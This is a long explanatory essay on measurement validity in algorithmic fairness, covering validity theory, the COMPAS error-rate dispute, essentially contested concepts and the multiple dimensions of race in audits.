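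- **They should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.** The peer ratings fail badly here, because their two traits correlate at 0.66. Peers seem to have formed a general impression of each person and rated both traits accordingly.
- **The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method.** Checking this requires at least three traits.

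The full table suggests that peers may be rating something broader than intelligence, such as how capable a person seems, although the bold figures alone might suggest that they judge intelligence moderately well. Campbell and Fiske found that most of the published data they examined did poorly, and that the method usually affected scores more than the trait did. In one of the better cases, 124 trainee psychologists rated themselves on 22 traits, and their teammates and the staff rated them too. Only 13 traits showed clear validity in all three comparisons between raters. Marsh and colleagues have since extended the approach with latent correlations, which estimate how strongly traits are related once measurement error is removed.

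Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two very similar methods of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ones. On this view, agreement between two risk tools that both rely on arrests is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. The laboratory results in the health study are stronger evidence of validity because they do not depend on billing.

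All of this assumes that the measures are meant to capture the same construct. If people's own descriptions of their race often differ from officers' descriptions, one of the two may be a poor measure, or both may be good measures of different things.

### Does causing harm make a measure invalid?

Psychologists and education researchers disagree about whether the effects of using a test affect its validity. Messick included social consequences in the overall judgment of validity, but he did not want people to treat "consequential validity" as a separate type. He thought validity belongs to how people interpret the scores and act on them, not to the test itself. A prediction of cost may therefore be valid for planning a hospital's budget but invalid for deciding who is most in need.

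Messick also held that harm to a group is evidence of a test's invalidity only if it occurs because the test leaves out part of the construct or captures something irrelevant. If the test accurately describes a real difference between groups, any resulting harm is a problem of social policy. Jacobs and Wallach do not make this distinction. They argue that people should not use measurements in any context where the consequences would compromise the values those people want to uphold.

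In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define validity much more narrowly. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In another paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh distinguish what it means for a test to be valid from how researchers can find out whether it is, and from when it is ethical to use the scores. On this view, calling an accurate test invalid because it does harm confuses truth with ethics, just as it would be a mistake to call a thermometer inaccurate because an employer uses it to decide whom to fire.

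The narrow definition keeps these questions apart, but it seems too easy to satisfy. Cost meets both conditions as a measure of need, because need exists and sicker patients cost more as a result. The definition would also have to require that this relationship be the same for Black and white patients, since the harm arose because it was not. For a race label, the first condition is the difficult one. If race is socially constructed, the researcher has to specify which social fact the label should respond to, such as how strangers classify the person.

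Shepard (2016) defends the broader view. She argues that testing validity is a form of theory testing, so there is no reason to expect a simple definition of validity, and simplicity should not be a goal in itself.

Using a measure can also change what it captures. When districts began to judge teachers by value-added scores, some teachers responded by "teaching to the test", so the scores came to depend more on test preparation and less on good teaching. Researchers therefore have to study how people use a measure to know whether it is accurate, even on the narrow definition of validity. Messick's distinction is more helpful for a fairness audit because it separates harms that need different remedies. The health algorithm did harm because it measured need badly, and a better label removed most of the bias. If it had measured need perfectly but the programme still had too few places, the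 remedy would have been to add places.

### How data scientists choose what to predict

Most data scientists have to choose their measures from data that someone else collected for another purpose, whereas psychologists who write a test can design the measure from scratch. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose a target variable, the outcome that a model learns to predict. The "bricolage" in the title means making do with whatever is at hand.

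The data scientists wanted a target that was valid, simple, easy to predict, cheap to obtain and usable elsewhere. They were flexible about validity but often strict about prediction. One would go ahead only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people hold firm on accuracy because they can express it as one number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence.

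Another participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease. That was hard to predict, so the participant switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the blood markers already in the model. The new target was easier to predict partly because it overlapped with the inputs. The participant accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.

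Many participants checked validity, though they seldom called it that. One pointed out that the length of a hospital stay depends on staffing and crowding as well as on illness, which is a point about discriminant validity. Another abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease after realising that the training data included only patients who had looked ill enough for a doctor to test. The model's accuracy had been good, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

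The fifteen participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and described their own work, so the study cannot show how common such compromises are. It does suggest how a competent team could keep using a label like cost. Guerdan and colleagues doubt that stricter planning rules would work when teams cannot collect new data. They recommend that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start, so that they do not gradually lower the standard for validity while trying to improve accuracy.

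In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) used a formal procedure to test measures of bias in language technology against eight criteria. Six came from Jacobs and Wallach's seven aspects of validity. The other two were whether the results stayed stable with different annotators and with different settings. Bommasani and Liang measured how strongly a text or model links a concept, such as "scientist", with each social group, and compared this with a stated benchmark, such as equal links with every group.

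The tests separated measures that had looked equally reasonable. Bommasani and Liang's measure for word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, closely followed US employment trends. Some earlier measures were uncorrelated with those trends, and others were negatively correlated. By their measures, methods for removing bias generally failed to reduce it and sometimes made it worse.

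Bommasani and Liang left out discriminant validity, the check for whether a measure also captures something else. They took their racial groups and the words representing them from earlier work with three categories (white, Hispanic and Asian) and none for Black people. They tested the measure of bias thoroughly but did not test the racial categories.

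## When people disagree about what is being measured

Bommasani and Liang's measure of bias needs a benchmark, such as equally strong links between "scientist" and every social group. Someone who thinks text should reflect who works in science would choose a different benchmark and find a different amount of bias in the same text. More data would not show which benchmark is right, because the disagreement is about what bias is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the best-known disputes about algorithmic fairness are of this kind, drawing on the philosophical idea of an essentially contested concept.

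### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

The idea comes from *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956), which begins with two arguments about a painting. People who argue about whether it is in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, so they can settle the matter by examining the paint. People who argue about whether it is a work of art may agree on every fact about the painting and still disagree about what makes something art. Gallie thought that arguments about art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life never end but can still be rational, with respectable evidence on each side.

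To show how this could happen, he imagines a sport like skittles that has no points, seasons or judges. Each team has its own style, with one bowling for speed, another for direction and another for spin. "The champions" are whichever team plays best, and every team's supporters believe that this is their team. The table lists his seven conditions for a concept of this kind and how each might apply to fairness.

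| Condition | In the sport | In algorithmic fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The concept expresses approval | "Champions" is a term of praise | Calling a system fair recommends it |
| What it approves of has several parts | Speed, direction, height, swerve and spin | False alarms, missed cases, the treatment of individuals |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | One team puts speed first | One auditor puts false alarms first |
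| New circumstances can change what counts | A slow alley calls for a change of method | Text generators raise questions that loan decisions did not |
| Each side knows that others use the concept differently | Supporters try to convert one another | COMPAS's critics and its developer replied to each other's tests |
| All sides look back to a shared model | An admired early team | Possibly the law against racial discrimination |
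| Competition between the uses plausibly improves the practice | Rivalry raises the standard of play | The COMPAS dispute led to proofs that some criteria conflict |

Gallie's last two conditions are meant to rule out cases where people only seem to disagree because they are talking about different things. If the teams in his example were playing different games, they would have nothing to argue about. His critics reply that a precise shared exemplar would settle the argument, while a vague one would not ensure that both sides were arguing about the same thing.

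Fairness fits the condition loosely. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a long debate within American equal protection law about whether that law forbids classifying people by race or forbids keeping a racial group in a lower position. Both sides in a fairness dispute can therefore appeal to the same law. Gallie admitted that none of his examples fits all seven conditions exactly.

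### Ambiguity, vagueness and error

Many disagreements have simpler causes, and the argument over COMPAS includes several of them.

**Ambiguity** means that a word has more than one meaning. ProPublica, in its reply to COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, wrote that 45% of Black "higher risk defendants were misclassified". But the figure refers to Black defendants with no new arrest, 45% of whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. Of the Black defendants it rated higher risk, about 40% had no new arrest, and the figure for white defendants was about the same. Either percentage could be called the misclassification rate, and a writer can remove the ambiguity by saying which defendants it is a percentage of.

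**Vagueness** means that a word has no sharp boundary. COMPAS's ten-point scale does not mark where "high risk" begins. ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk, and some critics thought the cut-off should be 7. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found large racial gaps in error rates with either cut-off, so removing the vagueness by choosing a boundary did not end the dispute.

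**Error** means that someone got a fact wrong. For example, ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset and included too large a share of reoffenders. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the two-year reoffending rate in the data was 45.1%, and a simple correction lowers it to 36.2%. The mistake had little effect on the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk, because that calculation excludes reoffenders.

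Bowker (2026) writes in *When I say … essentially contested concept* that "Precision cures vagueness; analysis resolves confusion", but neither settles a dispute over an essentially contested concept. In practice, these problems overlap. Gallie noted that a contested concept also starts out ambiguous and stays vague, so clearer definitions remove part of the disagreement and make the rest easier to see.

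### Jacobs and Wallach's argument

Jacobs and Wallach's case has four steps:

1. Fairness is a construct that people understand in several ways, some of which conflict.
2. A mathematical definition of fairness operationalises one of these understandings at most.
3. Two definitions are rival measures of the same thing only if they operationalise the same understanding.
4. The definitions in the best-known disputes operationalise different understandings.

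They conclude that these disputes are about values, although the participants present them as mathematical. They add that presenting them this way excludes the people the systems affect, who may have strong views about fairness but cannot follow an argument in equations.

For the first two steps, they point to the philosopher Richard Arneson, who distinguishes four understandings of equal opportunity alone. A formula that compares rates between groups could capture at most one or two of them. Some understandings require a remedy for past injustice, which no comparison of a system's current outputs can measure.

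The dispute between group fairness and individual fairness illustrates the other two. Group fairness requires a system to treat groups similarly, and individual fairness requires it to treat similar people similarly. Suppose a bank lends to 30% of the applicants in each of two groups, but chooses the most creditworthy applicants in one group and picks at random in the other. The approval rates are equal, but the bank has treated creditworthy applicants in the second group badly. An advocate of individual fairness can accept that the approval rates are correct and still object that they leave out something that matters.

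Individual fairness depends on which people count as similar. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who proposed the definition, suggested using the best available measure of similarity "as agreed upon by society". Jacobs and Wallach reply that society has no such agreement because similarity is contested.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that a high score meant the same thing for everyone. About 60% of the defendants rated higher risk were arrested again within two years, whether they were Black or white. This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV), and a tool with the same PPV in each group has predictive parity.

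ProPublica replied that the tool's mistakes fell unequally. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) as higher risk, but only 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). These percentages are the false positive rates (FPR) for the two groups. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated lower risk, was nearly half for white reoffenders and little more than a quarter for Black ones.

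Both sides had their main figures right. Chouldechova explained how this was possible with an identity, an equation that holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. The equation follows from counting flags in a group of 1,000 people. Of these people, $1000p$ reoffend, and the tool flags $1000p(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the $1000(1-p)$ people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

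Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for both Group A and Group B, but the base rate is 0.5 in Group A and 0.4 in Group B. Out of 1,000 people in Group A, 500 reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them, along with 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, so the FPR is 0.40. Out of 1,000 people in Group B, 400 reoffend. The tool flags 240 of them, along with 160 of the 600 who do not reoffend, so the FPR is about 0.27.

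A designer can decide which quantity will differ between the groups, but cannot make all three equal:

| Quantities made equal | Quantity that differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | FPR | 40% | 27% |
| PPV and FPR | FNR | 60% | 40% |
| FPR and FNR | PPV | 69% | 60% |

The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false alarms. In ProPublica's data, they were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both rates are probably too high because of the mistake in building the dataset, but the conflict remains as long as they differ.

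Base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both races, the Black false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times the white one. It was 1.9 times as high because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

The identity does not show which quantity ought to be equal. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the tool might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from a defendant's. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely this person is to reoffend, and predictive parity means the answer does not depend on race. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, and that chance did depend on race. The judge and the defendant are asking different questions, and a good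 answer to one is not a bad measurement of the other. On this central point, the COMPAS dispute fits Jacobs and Wallach's argument well.

### Are some definitions just bad statistics?

Other parts of the dispute are factual. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for reoffending, criminal history, age and gender. Anyone with the data can check that claim, whichever definition of fairness they prefer.

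Corbett-Davies and Goel object more generally that the popular definitions of fairness have statistical defects that make them poor tests of discrimination. Comparing error rates suffers from a problem they call infra-marginality. For example, suppose a court knows everyone's risk of reoffending exactly. Each person's risk is either 60% or 20%, and the court detains everyone at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
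|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 25 |
| People at 20% risk, all released | 50 | 75 |
| Detained people who would not have reoffended | 20 | 10 |
| All people who would not have reoffended | 60 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |

The court applies one rule to everybody and estimates risk without error, but its false positive rate is more than twice as high in Group A as in Group B. To equalise the rates, it would have to release some high-risk people in Group A or detain some low-risk people in Group B.

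This shows that unequal error rates are poor evidence that a court treats people of equal risk differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel think that treating people of equal risk alike is usually the right standard, and they argue it fits the law and the public interest. But that is a view about values, and someone who believes that a fair system spreads the burden of its mistakes evenly could accept every number in the table and still object to the result.

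Their criticism of calibration is more purely technical. A bank could score loan applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. People value calibration because they want a score to reflect a person's risk regardless of race, and this bank's scores are calibrated even though they leave out much of what the bank could know about that risk. Supporters and critics of calibration can share the same values and still see this flaw. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the formula has poor content validity as a measure of equal treatment.

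*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness, because people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. The argument rests on a moral judgment, which more statistics could not confirm or refute.

So the claim that disputes over definitions are disputes over values is not true of all of them. One way to tell which kind a dispute is would be to ask whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted the same numbers. In the bank case they probably would not, but in the COMPAS case they did.

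### Choosing a definition anyway

If every understanding of fairness is open to challenge, a developer might treat the choice as a matter of taste or put it off indefinitely. Gallie considered this problem. He thought people often cannot stay neutral, because they have to take a side in practical life, but that they can choose one rationally. An argument may persuade someone who is already wavering and still have some force for firm opponents, who then have to improve their own case.

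How a score is used can supply arguments of this kind. Chouldechova works out the effect of a high-risk rating that brings a harsher penalty. If the rating adds 12 months to a sentence, then given the false positive rates in the COMPAS data, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. That is a strong reason to care about false positives when judges use the score in sentencing. Some agencies use such scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A false positive may then benefit someone, and overlooking a person who needed the help may be the more serious mistake.

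Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to state which understanding of fairness they have operationalised. This is a modest requirement, and a company could meet it by announcing whichever definition its product already satisfies. Truong and colleagues ask for more detail. In their framework, developers have to specify three things: the harm or benefit at stake, the morally arbitrary factors that should not affect who gets it, and the morally decisive factors that can justify a difference. If $s$ and $s'$ are any two settings of the arbitrary factors and $d$ is a level of the decisive ones, a system $h$ is fair when

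$$F^h(\cdot \mid s, d) = F^h(\cdot \mid s', d),$$

where $F^h$ is the distribution of the harm or benefit. People who are alike in the decisive respects then have the same prospects, whatever their race.

ProPublica's complaint fits this form if the harm is a high-risk rating and the decisive factor is whether the defendant goes on to reoffend. Someone who thinks the decisive factor is the risk a court could know about beforehand would fill in $d$ differently, and might find no unfairness. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not settle which choice of $d is right, but it does give people without mathematical training a specific claim to dispute.

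### Can a measure of something contested be valid?

According to Jacobs and Wallach, some traditions of measurement hold that researchers cannot establish a measure's validity until people agree on a single understanding of the construct. Others, including their own, require only that researchers say which understanding they are using.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's realist definition of validity requires the attribute to exist and to cause the scores, which seems to favour the stricter rule. If "fairness" refers to several conflicting things, there is no single attribute to cause a fairness score. But a realist can accept a measure of one of those things. The gap between two groups' false positive rates exists whether or not anyone thinks it unjust. An audit can estimate that gap well or badly, but it cannot measure whether the gap makes the system unfair.

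An attribute can also be real without being natural. Money has value only because people accept it, but an accountant can still be right or wrong about how much a person owes.

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, holds an argument-based view in which researchers validate a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use by setting out the reasoning behind it and testing each step. They do not have to show that the attribute being measured exists. For example, a company can show that its customer satisfaction survey predicts repeat purchases without proving that each customer has a definite quantity of satisfaction. American professional standards for testing adopted this view in 2014.

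Realists can reply that a measure's success needs an explanation. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who were good at judging pitch also tended to be good at judging brightness and weight, and he concluded that general intelligence was real. If the existence of an attribute best explains why a measure predicts accurately, then evidence that the measure is valid is also evidence that the attribute exists.

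This inference is risky for categories that institutions have imposed. German foresters, for instance, found natural forests too disorderly to count easily, so they planted new ones that suited their methods of estimating timber. Their measurements then matched the forests closely because they had changed the forests. Similarly, a government that assigns housing and schooling by racial category will later find that the category predicts income and health. This shows that the category matters, but not that it describes a division that existed beforehand. Jacobs and Wallach quote the historian Ken Alder's remark that measures "create society".

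It seems safer to work in the opposite order. A researcher can first show that a measure serves a stated purpose, then develop a theory of why it works, and only claim that the construct exists if the theory explains a lot. The weakness is that a measure can serve one party's purpose and fail another's, as the health algorithm's cost predictions did.

Realism alone would not protect people from this kind of harm either. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which Corbett-Davies and Goel describe, an employer required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. A diploma is a real attribute that is easy to record accurately, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because a diploma had little to do with doing the job. An auditor therefore has to identify a definite fact for a measure to record, as the realists require, and then argue that this fact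 is relevant to the decision, as Kane would.

### Race and gender as contested constructs

The same requirements apply to the group labels in an audit. Jacobs and Wallach regard race and gender as essentially contested too, because people understand them differently across cultures and over time. Race does not strictly meet Gallie's first condition, since belonging to a race is not an achievement that people praise. But Jacobs and Wallach use "essentially contested" more broadly, for any construct that people understand in several ways that may conflict.

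A group fairness score therefore depends on two contested measures, one of fairness and one of the groups. Jacobs and Wallach compare this to the "layers of bias" that Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues describe in risk assessment, where each layer depends on those beneath it. ProPublica and Northpointe understood fairness differently, but both relied on the sheriff's race column. Recording race differently, as in the example of the two clerks, could have changed the false positive rates they were arguing about.

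## Race as one attribute or as several dimensions

The two clerks who disagreed about twenty people in the earlier example may both have done their jobs well, because one recorded racial self-classification and the other recorded observed race. In *The multiple dimensions of race*, the sociologist Wendy Roth (2016) counts these as two of six dimensions. Roth argues that because researchers use one word for all six, they often compare "several distinct, albeit correlated, variables".

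Readers usually cannot tell which of the six dimensions of race a researcher measured. Martinez, Andrabi and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Utilization of Race and Ethnicity in Major Epidemiology Journals*, reviewed 414 American studies from five leading journals. Only four included a definition of race or ethnicity, and most did not describe how the researchers had measured it.

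### Roth's six dimensions

Hanna and colleagues adapted Roth's scheme for research on algorithms. The table follows their version but restores ancestry, using the definition from Martinez and colleagues.

| Dimension | Meaning | Usual measure | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How a person describes their own race when no list of options is given | Open-ended question | Voting, political mobilisation, social networks, attitudes |
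| Racial self-classification | The category a person chooses on a form with fixed options | Survey question with a list | Population change, births and deaths, rates of disease |
| Observed race | The race that other people take a person to be | An interviewer's judgment | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice, healthcare |
| Reflected race | The race a person believes that others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify themselves |
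| Phenotype | Physical features, such as skin colour, that people use in racial classification | An interviewer's rating or an instrument | The same outcomes as observed race |
| Ancestry | The racial or geographic origins of a person's forebears | Family history, genetic tests or "blood quantum", a fraction of Native American descent | Membership of a Native American tribe |

Hanna and colleagues divide observed race by how much the observer knows about the person. An officer deciding which car to stop has only the driver's appearance to judge by, so a study of racial profiling needs observers who judge race from appearance alone. A landlord may hear an applicant's accent and read their surname, so a study of housing discrimination needs observers who have had some contact with the person.

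Phenotype can also mean several things. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) distinguishes three ways to record skin colour. An instrument is best for research on medical sensors, an interviewer's rating may be best for research on discrimination, and a person's own rating can show where they think they stand in society. However, an interviewer's rating can reflect more than physical appearance. *Measuring the Diverging Components of Race* (Campbell, Bratter and Roth, 2016) describes research in which observers judged the same person's skin to be darker when that person had a distinctively Latino name.

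Hanna and colleagues left out ancestry because geneticists and sociologists have criticised researchers for describing genetic ancestry as race, and commercial DNA tests for what they lead customers to believe about their race. This is a good reason to keep genetic results out of a race column, but a weaker reason to ignore family history. The National Academies distinguish genetic ancestry, the lines of descent through which a person inherited DNA, from known ancestry, what the person has learned about their forebears. Under the "one-drop rule", American law and custom defined people with any known African ancestor as Black, whatever they looked like, so known ancestry could determine how others treated them. Whether it matters in an audit today depends on whether the people or software making the decision have that information.

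### When the dimensions disagree

Campbell and her co-authors give the example of Raquel, a Dominican woman in New York with light skin and European features. She identifies as Black because she has some African ancestry. Her Latino neighbours may see her as Dominican, her white employers as Latina, and strangers as white. Raquel therefore has no single observed race, and a researcher has to decide whose observation to use.

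*Socially-assigned race and health*, a review of research on how people think others classify them, treats this as a question of construct validity. Surveys seldom ask who is doing the classifying, and researchers tend to assume that the dominant group's views matter most because its members control more resources. That assumption may be reasonable for a study of hiring, where employers' perceptions count, but it would be a poor one for a study of whether Raquel's neighbours accept her as one of their own.

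A harder case is a wowho ticks "white" on forms but whom shopkeepers and police officers treat as Black. Some researchers take self-classification as the standard and would call the officers' record a misclassification. Her own answer is probably the better guide to how she votes, but the officers' record is better for a study of police searches because officers act on what they see. If she knows how strangers see her, her reflected race is Black, and she may report discrimination in a survey. If she doesn't know, her reflected race is white, and the survey could miss discrimination that happened.

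After migration, the race people select on a form can differ from the race others see them as. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that people in the Dominican Republic use "Black" to describe Haitians. A Dominican whom Americans see as Black may therefore not choose that label on an American form. The form can also make people's self-classification differ from their racial identity. Many Latinos who think of themselves as *mestizo*, or mixed, select only one race when they answer the standard census question.

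Ancestry is another source of disagreement between measures of race. According to the National Academies, about 18% of American adults are multiracial when counted by the races of their parents, grandparents and earlier ancestors. Counting people who tick two or more boxes gives a lower figure, and asking people whether they identify as "mixed or multiracial" gives the lowest. These counts measure different things, so none is a mistaken estimate of another. A Pew survey cited by Campbell and colleagues found that more than 60% of people who reported mixed racial ancestry did not identify as multiracial on a questionnaire.

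### How one race column can misstate a disparity

Hanna and colleagues draw three conclusions from Roth's work. A person's race can differ from one dimension to another. The dimensions also influence one another, since people's appearance and their sense of how others see them partly determine how they identify. Most importantly, different harms work through different dimensions, so a researcher who measures the wrong one may misstate a racial disparity.

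Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, are less accurate on darker skin. In a University of Michigan study cited by the National Academies, they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Comparing patients by race revealed the problem, but the relevant dimension is phenotype, because the device responds to pigment. Among patients who identify as Black, those with lighter skin therefore face a different risk from those with darker skin.

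Race affects police searches through observed race, which is the race officers perceive a person to be. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 classify themselves as Black. Police officers see 160 of those 200 as Black, along with 20 people who classify themselves as something else. The officers search 30% of the people they see as Black and 10% of everyone else.

| Self-classification | Observed race | People | Searched |
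|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 160 | 48 (30%) |
| Black | Not Black | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Not Black | Black | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Not Black | Not Black | 780 | 78 (10%) |

An auditor who has the officers' labels finds a gap of 20 percentage points in search rates. An auditor who has only self-classification finds a gap of 15.5 points, because officers searched 52 of the 200 people who call themselves Black (26%) and 84 of the other 800 (10.5%). Both auditors count the same 136 searches, and the difference between their results does not come from recording errors.

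The gap shrinks by a predictable amount. Let $a$ be the share of self-classified Black people whom officers see as Black, and $b$ the share of everyone else whom they see as Black. If the searches depend only on observed race, then

$$\text{gap by self-classification} = (a - b) \times \text{gap by observed race}.$$

Here $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 20/800, or 0.025, so the gap is $0.775 \times 20 = 15.5$ points. Since $a - b$ cannot be more than 1, using self-classification can only understate a gap of this kind.

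The result can reverse if something else also affects the searches. Suppose the 40 people who call themselves Black but whom officers do not see as Black live in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and officers search 60% of them. The gap is then 25.5 points by self-classification and 17.6 by observed race. An auditor should therefore not assume that a mismatched measure understates the gap.

Self-classified race is sometimes a better measure than observed race. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender whose software rejects 30% of those who tick "Black" on a form and 10% of the rest. The gap in rejection rates is 20 points by self-classification. If observers classify some applicants differently from how they classify themselves, the gap by observed race might be only 16.8 points. The software has no information about applicants' appearance, so observed race is the less accurate measure of how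 it treats them.

An auditor with both labels can test which one predicts searches. In the table, the search rate depends on how officers see people and does not change with how people classify themselves. Penner and Saperstein (2015) used this approach on real arrests in *Disentangling the Effects of Racial Self-identification and Classification by Others*. They found that people whom others classified as Black had much higher odds of arrest, even if they did not identify as Black. Such tests need a lot of data because they rely on the people whose labels disagree. With only 20 people in one row, chance could easily move the search rate from 30% to 20% or 40%.

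The choice also matters more when the labels disagree more often. A review, *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, compares people's own race with the race observers attributed to them, using a large American health survey. The two matched for 98% of white respondents and 96% of Black respondents, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. However, the National Academies describe the survey's measure as reflected race, so the figures probably show how often people's own race matched the race they thought others saw them as.

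If those beliefs are accurate, a 20-point gap in searches between people seen as Black and people seen as white would be at least 18.8 points when measured by self-classification. If officers instead targeted people they saw as Pacific Islanders, a 20-point gap would shrink to 7 points or less by the same measure. Hanna and colleagues' warning therefore matters much more for some groups than for others.

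### One construct or several?

Roth calls concepts such as self-classification and observed race dimensions of race, which suggests that they are aspects of one thing, but she also calls them distinct variables. Which view a researcher adopts affects what they should do when a person's self-classification and observed race differ. If both reflected one underlying attribute, as several questionnaire answers may reflect life satisfaction, each would be an imperfect measure of the person's true race. The researcher could then combine them to reduce the error, as with repeated measurements of height.

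The search example illustrates possible evidence against this idea. Suppose each person had a true race and officers searched people according to it. Each label would then be evidence of a person's true race. Among people whom officers see as Black, those who also call themselves Black would be more likely to be truly Black, so officers would search them more often than those who do not. In the example, officers search 30% of each group.

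Observed race and self-classification cannot both measure a single true race perfectly, because they disagree about 60 people. This undermines the possible reply that observed race measures true race perfectly, since the same reasoning applied to the lending example would make self-classification the perfect measure. These cases are invented, so researchers still have to find out whether real harms follow such patterns.

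Combining the dimensions into a weighted sum, as in a formative model, does not solve the problem. In the example, the sum that best predicts searches would put all the weight on observed race, while the sum that best predicts lending would put it all on self-classification. "Race" would then mean something different in each study, so the researcher might as well name the dimension used.

Still, the dimensions share more than a name, since they all depend on a society's racial categories. Observed race, for example, is the category that others apply to a person, and reflected race is the category that the person believes others apply. For measurement, it seems best to treat the dimensions as several related constructs.

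If race has several dimensions, no single true race lies behind the labels, but a label can still be wrong. For instance, the official who fills in a death certificate may enter a different race from the one the person chose on the census. The entry is an error when researchers calculate a group's death rate by dividing its deaths by its census population, because the two counts put the same person in different groups. It may still accurately record how the official saw the person.

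Benthall and Haynes recommend treating each label as the record of an event, stored with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. An auditor could then at least work out which dimension of race a column records, which nobody can do for the Broward County file.

### The case for a single self-reported category

Collecting several measures is expensive, and many researchers regard one self-reported answer as the "gold standard". It takes a single question and no observer. It also matches the census, so a sample is easier to compare with the population. It also lets people speak for themselves, which matters after a long history of officials assigning races to them. The National Academies cite research linking poorer mental health to feeling that others do not accept one's racial identity.

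In the health survey, the labels rarely differed for Black or white Americans, so a single self-reported category will often be good enough for comparing these two groups in a large dataset.

Treating race as one attribute works less well for people who do not fit one category. Mickel notes that most datasets allow only one racial category per person, so people with several racial identities are recorded under one of them or as "Other". If a dataset lists Afro-Latinos only as Latino, an auditor cannot tell whether a model treats them worse than lighter-skinned Latinos.

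People also change their answers. *Diversity-in-a-dish* cites an analysis of census data which found that 9.8 million people, or about 6.1% of respondents, reported a different race or ethnicity in 2010 than in 2000. A different answer may mean that the question is unreliable or that the person has changed how they identify, and in either case the date of the answer matters.

A more basic objection is that self-classification may not capture the basis on which others discriminate. The National Academies mention that several scholars have found it ironic that the census stopped recording observed race at about the time the government began using racial data to fight discrimination.

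Reflected race, the race people believe others see them as, offers a partial compromise. A survey can ask people how they identify and then ask what race "a stranger passing by on the street" would take them to be. People still answer for themselves, and the researcher gets some information about how others treat them, though people may be wrong about how others see them. The compromise shows that researchers can respect people's own descriptions without using them for every purpose.

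### Race as a relation, and racism as the object of study

Roth's scheme replaces one race column with as many as six, but each column still assigns a value to every individual. Hanna and colleagues also make the more radical argument that race is better understood as a property of institutions and of relations between groups than as a trait of individuals. Similarly, a person is a tenant because of a legally enforced arrangement with a landlord, not because of anything about their body.

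Mickel's comparison of countries supports this view. People of mixed African ancestry who count as Black in the United States would be classed as "coloured" in South Africa. Australians use "Black" for Aboriginal people, whom Americans would not put in that category. A person's race can therefore change when they move abroad, even though their body and ancestry stay the same.

On this view, the usual fairness formulas wrongly treat groups as interchangeable. If COMPAS's false positive rates had been swapped, so that white defendants had the higher one, the tool would have failed the equal error rates test by the same amount. The formula leaves out the history of slavery and segregation that one of these groups has faced. Hanna and colleagues, drawing on critical race theorists, object that such criteria require sameness between groups without accounting for the hierarchy among them.

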